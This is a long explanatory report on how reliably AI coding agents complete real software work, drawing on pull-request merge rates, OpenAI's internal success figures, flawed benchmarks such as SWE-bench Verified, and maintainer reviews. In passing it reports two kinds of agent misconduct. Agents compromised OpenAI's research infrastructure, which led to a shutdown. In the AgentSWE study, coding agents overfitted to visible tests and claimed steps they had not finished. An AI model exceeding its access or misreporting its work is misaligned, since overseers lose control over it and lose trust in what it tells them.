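Fixes and features made up almost the same shares of Claude Code pull requests as of human ones, but developers used Claude Code more for refactoring, documentation and tests. These figures cover only merged pull requests and don't give a merge rate for each purpose, so it is unclear whether people outperform agents on bug fixes, on documentation or slightly on everything. The Claude Code pull requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for human ones, and 40% of them served several purposes, compared with 12% of human ones.

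An agent's pull request may include human work by the time it is merged. Developers revised 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests after the first version, compared with 41.5% of the human ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Nearly half of the revisions to Claude Code's pull requests included a bug fix, and Claude helped write some of the revisions. Claude Code and human pull requests differed more in how often projects accepted them.

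### Does a high merge rate mean high ability?

The high acceptance rate for documentation may mean that the work is easy to approve. Pinna and colleagues caution that reviewers may apply lower standards to it. A misleading sentence in a manual rarely makes a test fail, so the automatic checks that led to 99 of the rejections in Ehsani and colleagues' study would seldom catch it. None of the studies measures how strictly reviewers treat different types of change, and differences in strictness could explain some of the gap in acceptance between documentation and performance changes.

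Many pull requests get little or no visible review. Russo found that only 39.7% of those in the AIDev subset drew a review or comment from another account. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar figure from other researchers, who found no record of human review for 61.4%. In Russo's data, 57.7% of merges happened within six minutes. Such a fast merge often reflects only the judgment of the person who ran the agent, though that person may have tested the code before opening the pull request.

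Merge rates also depend on which tasks developers give to agents. Changes to software licences and access tokens were the rarest categories in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data and had some of the highest merge rates. The researchers suggest that developers prefer to do work with legal or financial consequences themselves. If they give agents only the simplest cases, agents can have a high merge rate on licence changes without being able to handle difficult ones. The choice of tasks can also lower merge rates. Nakashima and colleagues found a pull request that nobody had intended to merge, which its author described as "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this".

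Acceptance also depends heavily on the receiving project. Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same 280 repositories and found that the variance in rejection between repositories was 2.4 times as large for agents. The role of the person who launched the agent, such as owner or outsider, explained only about a tenth of the variation between repositories in rejecting agents' work.

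Even within one type of task, merge rates can vary widely between repositories. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents (the usual five and Google's Jules), confirming by hand that each was a performance fix. The repositories that had been least receptive to agents' earlier pull requests merged 33% of the fixes, while the most receptive merged 84%. This 51-point gap is far larger than the 29-point gap between chores and performance work in Pinna and colleagues' table. Merged and rejected fixes differed little in the kind of inefficiency they addressed or the tests they added.

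Pinna and colleagues, Ehsani and colleagues, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues all report acceptance rates by task type without adjusting for the repository. If projects that accept changes readily receive more documentation changes and stricter projects receive more performance changes, the gap between the published rates exaggerates the difference in how well agents do the two tasks. The rates are still useful for someone deciding what to submit to a project, particularly if the project has dealt with agents before. They are much weaker evidence of which tasks an agent can complete correctly, since even a merged performance fix may not make the code faster.

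### Does the ranking hold for newer models?

The studies identify the agent that opened each pull request but not the model inside it, so the dates of the data are the best available guide to which models were used. Watanabe and colleagues' data begin on the day Anthropic released Claude Code, when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AIDev subset ends on 30 July 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. Qi and colleagues' data run to 24 October 2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' end just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. None covers a model from 2026. Since these data were collected, the length of task that leading agents can finish has grown from a few hours to about a working week.

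The merge rate for performance fixes, which ranked lowest in the earlier data, changed little in the newer data from 2025. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, projects merged 57% of those that had reached a decision, compared with 55% in the earlier data. However, the two samples overlap, and the newer one extends the period by less than three months.

Some evidence suggests that the gaps in merge rates between task types narrowed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each repository's history with agents into four equal periods. By the last period, merge rates for many categories had moved to between about 60% and 75%. Rates had risen for new functions, cloud services and user interfaces, slipped for documentation, and fallen sharply for tests. The overall merge rate hardly changed. These periods don't correspond to model generations, because one project's last period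 might fall in July and another's in November.

The evidence of improvement is clearer for Devin. Pinna and colleagues found that its merge rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, even though a growing share of its pull requests added new features, which projects accept less readily than most other work. Better models could explain the rise, but so could users learning which tasks to give Devin and how to describe them.

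## How often do agents finish real work inside AI companies?

In October 2026, researchers gave two-to-four-hour tasks to coding agents at OpenAI, and the agents finished 46% of them without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The agents ran on newer models than those behind the open-source merge rates, and the tasks were work the researchers needed done. But 46% is about half the success rate that METR's time horizons would suggest for tasks of that length, and people disagree about why.

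### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents, both titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", came out on 6 September and describes the basic method. The second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", came out on 18 November and has newer results.

The September report covers researchers' everyday sessions with agents. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and didn't plot any result with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

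A researcher might ask an agent to find out why an evaluation gives different scores on two machines, a job that could take a person three hours. If the agent finds and fixes the cause without help, the task counts as an unaided success. If the researcher has to point it to the right settings file, the task can still count as a success, but one with an intervention. If the researcher closes the session without checking the fix, the outcome may be impossible to determine, in which case the task isn't counted.

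Leaving out unclear cases can make the success rate look too high or too low. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI's figures for how long the tasks take humans are also less certain than METR's, because they are all estimates.

OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The new figures therefore don't simply extend the September charts.

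### Success by length of task

The first two rows of the table show the unaided success rates, which are the same in EconoTimes and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's formula to those rates. The fit assumes that the tasks in each group take the geometric midpoint of its time range, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

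| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for the leading models on benchmarks. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The October curve therefore falls more gently with length and still reaches 80% only on very short tasks.

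Estimates from two data points are imprecise, especially at 80%, which is far outside the range of the data. If October's rate for the longer tasks had been 33%, the implied 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be about 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would vary only between about 2.3 and 2.1 hours.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the work they gave to agents between March and October. It also tightened its security rules during that period. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. From 7 August, it allowed its Astra model to run only in higher-security research environments. An agent that lacks access to a file or a machine may fail at a task it could otherwise do, so the October figures may slightly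 understate what the models could have done under March's rules.

### Success by kind of work

Agents' success rates varied much more by kind of work than by task length. OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, EconoTimes reports. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two task-length groups in October. Some of the gap may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

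A training run can last for weeks, and somebody has to notice when a machine fails or the model stops improving. An agent can check the logs regularly and compare them with what a healthy run looks like. Inference and serving code runs the finished model and delivers its answers to users, and it has to be fast as well as correct, often across many machines. Open-source projects were also least willing to merge agents' performance changes, which suggests that agents may be weak at performance work in general, although the two measures are very different.

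Agents also seem to be good at troubleshooting. OpenAI's September report describes colleagues' impression that agents excel at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone instead. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't depend on an AI classifier's judgment. People with broken experiments also have good reason to keep asking for help if the agent's advice doesn't work.

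OpenAI used a classification from Epoch AI to sort agents' token use by the kind of work researchers were delegating. The classification divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

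This shift could raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose monitoring makes up 10% of delegated tasks and succeeds 79% of the time, while everything else succeeds 25% of the time. If monitoring grows to 30% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 41% with the same agents. So the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show that the agents' ability doubled, although it is a good measure of how much more often delegation worked.

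### What the researchers think of the results

According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", poor-quality output that someone has to sort through or clean up. They said people had come up with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage over AI in coming up with ideas would last.

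The same researchers say they would give up a lot to keep their agents, even though the agents fail more often than they succeed on tasks of two hours or more. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. EconoTimes also reports that the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power. The questions were hypothetical, and people often overstate what they would sacrifice when they don't have to follow through.

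One explanation is that a failed attempt doesn't set a researcher back much if other agents are working at the same time. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. In October, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If four agents work on different tasks and each has a 46% chance of finishing, the researcher can expect nearly two finished tasks from a few minutes of typing, and about two failures to notice and deal with.

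At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI says the recent growth may have several causes, including more activity and a shift to more expensive models, so the growth doesn't show that the agents became more valuable at the same rate. Few software teams could spend this much, and a team that runs one agent on a cheaper model may see lower success rates than OpenAI does.

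### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research. Its October 2026 safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Both findings are compatible with OpenAI's data. An agent that handles most monitoring but only a quarter of serving code would speed up some steps, but people would still have to do the others, and those would limit the overall pace.

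According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The 26% weights each task by the time it would take a human, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a share of only the delegated tasks of a certain length, so a company that delegated very little but chose those tasks well could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

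Outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic's agents compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

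### Is the real horizon tens of times shorter?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, used OpenAI's and Google's internal figures to attack the best-known forecasts of AI progress. The November post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims that the tasks agents reliably finish inside these companies are tens of times shorter than benchmarks imply. In September, Naam (2026) had already questioned whether AI would soon improve itself at an explosive rate, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

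Naam compares each company's internal horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time in the company's own work, with an estimate based on benchmarks. To get that estimate, Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR-style time horizon. When matched to the models in use, the estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

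Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes that METR's formula gives for October, so Naam's reading of the internal data looks reasonable.

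The ratio of 33 is more credible than the ratio of 133. If the internal horizon is 12 minutes in both comparisons, a ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's 80% horizons have generally been between a fifth and a tenth of its 50% horizons, so GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours would put its 80% horizon between 4 and 8 hours, which is consistent with 6.6 hours. By the same proportions, the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implied by the ratio of 133 would require a 50% horizon of roughly 130 to 270 hours.

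The gap is smaller at 50% success, but still very large. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. This assumes that the 40-hour figure is a 50% horizon and that researchers mostly used models about as strong as Astra, but it avoids the conversion from ECI and the unreliable 80% estimates. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a typical METR curve should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46%.

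Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The implied horizons for March and October also suggest a growing gap, but the evidence is weaker at 50% success. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.9-fold in seven months, while OpenAI's implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The gap would then have widened by about half, and a change in the tasks could easily produce a difference of that size.

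### What could produce the gap

Naam considers three objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The objection to ECI casts some doubt on the exact ratios, but a gap remains without it. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with a benchmark estimate for the models in use there. It matters more for the ratio of 133, because the best model on 1 September may have belonged to another company. Naam argues that Anthropic should publish comparable data, which would settle the point.

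Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Somebody finished each of METR's timed tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a bug that has disappeared or to get an unworkable idea to work. If a fifth of tasks are impossible for anyone, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80%, and its 80% horizon becomes meaningless. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October data would raise the success rates to about 58% and 44%. The implied 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to about 4, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. So impossible tasks could account for a factor of two or three, but not for 18 or 33 unless they made up far more than a fifth of the tasks.

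How human help is counted could matter more. OpenAI reported in September that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so counting the aided successes would have more than doubled the success rate. If the same proportion held in October, which is uncertain, the 35% success rate for these tasks would rise to at least 70%, and the 50% horizon would be around 15 to 20 hours.

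METR's agents don't get help during a task, so it would be unfair to count every aided success. But METR writes out full instructions beforehand, whereas a researcher may type one line and supply the missing details later. An intervention shows that the agent couldn't do the task only if it rescues the agent from a mistake, not if it supplies information that METR would have put in the instructions. The difference between aided and unaided work also helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the intern as working under human direction, which is a much easier standard to meet than finishing alone.

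OpenAI and METR may measure task length differently. METR uses the time a newcomer would need. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use, Johnston, Holtz and other researchers from OpenAI and universities estimated the time "an experienced human" would need. If OpenAI's internal figures use a similar standard, a task listed at three hours might take one of METR's newcomers nine. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 78% of nine-hour tasks, compared with 90% of three-hour tasks. The lower prediction is closer to OpenAI's 46% but still well above it.

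People also delegate harder work as models improve. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers who once gave agents only the clearest three-hour jobs may now give them vague ones too. That would hold down the measured success rate while the agents improved, and it could make progress on real work look slower than progress on benchmarks. The success rate might instead overstate improvement if researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

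Naam's explanation is that real work is messy. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, which favours clear problems with definite answers. The judgment tasks in METR's November update offer some support. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and both are very different from ordinary programming, but they show that the same models can look much weaker when no program can check the answer. OpenAI's researchers made a similar complaint about research judgment.

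Each of these causes could explain a modest part of the gap, and together they could plausibly explain most of it, even if neither METR nor OpenAI made a serious error. OpenAI's rates are the better guide for a team that wants an agent to do the team's loosely described work unsupervised, although OpenAI's researchers have unusually capable models and generous budgets. METR's horizons are more informative about work with complete instructions and an automatic check.

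OpenAI's standard may also be too lenient, because a classifier that judges a session can detect whether the agent did what the researcher asked but may miss code that will be hard to maintain or an analysis that turns out to be wrong a month later. Some of the "slop" researchers complained about may therefore have been counted as successes.

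## Does code that passes its tests count as finished work?

Code that passes its tests often isn't finished. In the METR (2026) study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing changes. If the standard is that a maintainer would merge the code, many tasks no longer count as ones agents handle well. Even merged code may not do what its description claims. Test results are also less reliable than they look, because some tests reject correct code and some models have already seen the answers.

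### How hidden tests grade a fix

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real issues described earlier, was the standard test of coding agents from August 2024 until early 2026. Its problems come from SWE-bench, a larger set from 2023. Each pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it.

The agent doesn't see the tests that grade its change. The change must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before, and it fails if even one test of either kind fails.

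Judging a repair by its tests works well when the tests check only what the program does. Any correct repair of the calendar program will pass a test that checks only which date follows 28 February 2028. But suppose the original developer moved the date arithmetic into a new function named "next_day" and wrote a test that calls it. The agent can't know that name, so the test crashes and a correct repair fails.

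OpenAI created the Verified set to remove such problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

### Why OpenAI gave up on the benchmark

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of these problems.

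In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had tests that imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the issue description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but models received the description of only one. They often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

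The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, so about 16% of the benchmark is flawed if all the other problems are sound. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

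Exposure to the tasks during training, by contrast, raises scores. The 12 projects and their bug fixes are public, so models have probably been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

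To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another fix from the task's identifier alone. Every model OpenAI tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score, so older results can't simply be corrected for it.

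OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro. On that benchmark's 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and one by experienced engineers found 249.

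Some of those tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A score on such a benchmark therefore counts some good work as failed and some bad work as passed, in proportions that are hard to know. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the fact that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests are often a poor standard for judging other solutions.

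### What maintainers rejected

Even sound tests would leave out much of what a maintainer cares about. For its 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written changes meant to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. METR told them that the changes had passed tests, but not whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

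METR mixed 47 of the original human fixes in with the agents' work. The projects had already merged all of these fixes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree, and a project's standards can change, so METR reported the agents' results as a percentage of that human rate. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's work, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

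The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to something they would merge, and they rated about 85% of the human fixes at 80% or higher. When METR counted every change rated at least 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

METR sorted the rejections by seriousness. The mildest were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for changes that fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious were for changes that passed every test but didn't properly fix the issue.

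The balance between these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't work properly. Maintainers accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4. Many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed, but maintainers rejected them as poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

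METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. The table shows how much the horizon changes when maintainers decide what counts as a success.

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
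| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by one standard and ties for last by the other. The exact time horizons, in minutes, are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not that the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that led the benchmark when they were released.

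All five models date from 2024 or 2025. The issues were small, and human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, which made the reviews less realistic, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR expects that better instructions could prevent many of the code quality complaints.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

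Paying maintainers to review every change by every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Failing any blocker results in a score of zero. A change that passes them all gets a weighted score that also counts less serious criteria, such as readability.

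Hidden tests check whether the code works. If a correct solution uses different function names from the tests, a language model adapts the tests to those names, which deals with the problem in the pylint task. Other programs check that the agent hasn't changed unrelated files. A language model checks the code's style against the maintainer's written instructions.

The grader also checks the tests that the agent writes by running them on the original, broken code, where they must fail. If an agent fixed the leap-year bug and added a test that 2 March follows 1 March, that test would pass on the old code too. It would not detect the bug, so the agent would lose credit for it.

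One task shows how strict the criteria can be. The agent had to write a single C++ function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the whole change scored zero. A busier maintainer might well have merged it and corrected those few lines by hand.

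Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps this method but has harder tasks from 55% more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also has 43% more blockers, with more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a careful developer would infer from a short request. Suppose a user reports the leap-year crash in the calendar's month view, and the code for reminders has the same fault. An agent that repairs only the month view fixes the reported crash but would fail a thoroughness criterion.

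| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 widened from about 10 points to about 28. Models that score close together on one benchmark can be far apart on a more demanding one. The tasks grew and the grading became stricter at the same time, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. Two weeks after the benchmark's release, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which raised the best score to the 49.1% mentioned earlier.

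A score of 49.1% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes. An agent that cleared the blockers on 60% of tasks and earned 82% of the available points on those would also score about 49%. Since no change can earn more than full marks, the share that clears the blockers must be at least as high as the score. The score also depends on which tasks are included. On the first version, Lu and colleagues scored Opus 4.8 at 51.8% across all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

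Cognition has a commercial interest in how people see these models. Low scores support its argument that software engineering by agents is "far from solved", a problem Devin is meant to address. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top places, though, so the ranking doesn't obviously favor Cognition. A bigger weakness is that Cognition keeps the tasks private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition says, based on its own analysis, that its benchmark wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

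The newest models also fell short of a professional standard in a test outside Cognition. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### When the agent can see the tests

Developers usually let an agent see and run the project's tests, which helps it find mistakes but also allows it to write code that works for those tests and little else. *AgentSWE* (2026) measures this by having coding agents build or improve other AI agents to meet a written requirement. The coding agent can try its work on visible cases, and the researchers then score the result on cases it hasn't seen.

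The strongest coding agents averaged 19.1 on tasks that required building a new agent and 31.6 on tasks that required editing an existing one. On tasks that called for better performance, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. Many coding agents had fitted their work to the visible cases. For example, a customer-service agent built this way might recognise the wording of its five sample questions but be unable to answer a sixth. Other results looked complete but didn't work. Some coding agents also reported finishing steps that, according to their own records, they hadn't finished.

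These averages probably understate how well agents do at everyday programming, because building an AI agent is an unusual job and an agent's behaviour is harder to specify than a date function's. The averages also depend on Codex, which the researchers used to write the requirements, cases and grading criteria, and on the language models they used as judges. The failures are easier to generalise from. Once an agent has worked against a set of tests, passing them is weak evidence that the code works, and a developer needs a few fresh cases to check it.

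### Merged fixes that weren't faster

Human approval can be equally weak evidence when reviewers can't see the property that matters. A slow program and a fast one give the same answers, so ordinary tests can't show whether a performance fix worked. Someone has to time the old and new code repeatedly, because running times vary even when nothing has changed.

The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line fix by Codex four minutes after opening the pull request, with no review or comment. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that the program wouldn't recalculate it when the user zoomed. Qi and colleagues read the code and found that it checked for a stored copy of the audio but never stored one, so the program kept repeating the calculation for audio it had decoded.

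Researchers re-ran 30 of the merged performance fixes in their 2025 data to find out how often such fixes make code faster. They built each project before and after the fix and timed the same operation on three sizes of workload, 12 times per version at each size. They counted a fix as successful if it made the largest workload at least 5% faster, by a statistically significant margin, and matched any speed-up claimed in the pull request. Eighteen of the 30 succeeded. Three made the code faster but by less than the pull request claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

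So two fifths of these merged fixes didn't deliver what they should have. The proportion among all merged performance fixes could be higher or lower, because Qi and colleagues included only fixes that also changed a test and could run without a network, a database or a graphics processor.

They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement. Only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, or a 1.2-fold speed-up where the claim had no number. Thirteen showed no improvement. One fix was supposed to make a function two to seven times faster, but on the largest input the function ran at 40% of its former speed. Another pull request described an optimisation that wasn't in the code.

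Maintainers may have sensed that something was wrong with these fixes, but they seldom checked. Only 3% of the discussions of all 480 rejected fixes included a request for a measurement. The results can't show whether maintainers are good at telling real speed-ups from false ones, because Qi and colleagues timed the rejected fixes only three times per version, mostly on workloads an AI agent had made up, and judged them by a looser rule.

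A fix that does speed up a program can also make it less correct. One rejected fix made a browser tool 1.19 times faster, but the new version found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page. Of the 30 merged fixes, 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but the projects accepted them without a test that would reveal them.

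The agents' own tests offered little protection either. Only 11% of all the performance fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Several of the rejected fixes added tests that also passed on the old, slow code. FrontierCode's graders look for this fault, and any developer can find it by running the new tests before applying the fix.

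## What makes a programming task hard for today's agents?

Coding agents in late 2026 fail most often on tasks with many requirements, where missing one spoils the result. They also do worse when the instructions leave out information they need, and when months may pass before anyone learns whether a decision was right. Real projects often combine these difficulties, which makes them hard to measure separately.

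Simple measurements of a task explain little about why agents find it hard. The forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are so much stronger at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The author attributes these results mostly to the method and the data, but is somewhat more convinced than before that no simple, measurable property explains the pattern. Studies that build tasks around a particular difficulty, or deliberately remove it, have been more informative.

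### Requirements scattered across a company

Most benchmarks give the agent a complete description of the work. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead places the agent in a simulated software company, where it has to find out what to build. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, and 26 simulated colleagues who each know only part of the relevant information.

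Cornelißen (2026) describes the set-up in more detail in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*. The agent starts with a note averaging just over 200 words. It also has a project board, documents in several versions, old chats and past pull requests, but crucial requirements are spread among an average of six colleagues. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, settle contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

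For the calendar program, the opening note might be a request for shared calendars. One colleague knows that guests mustn't see private events. Another knows that the phone app still needs the old data format, although someone wrote in a planning document that the company had dropped it. An agent that reads only the note could write excellent code that still shows guests private events or breaks the phone app.

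The table shows the results for the best three of the 11 models.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
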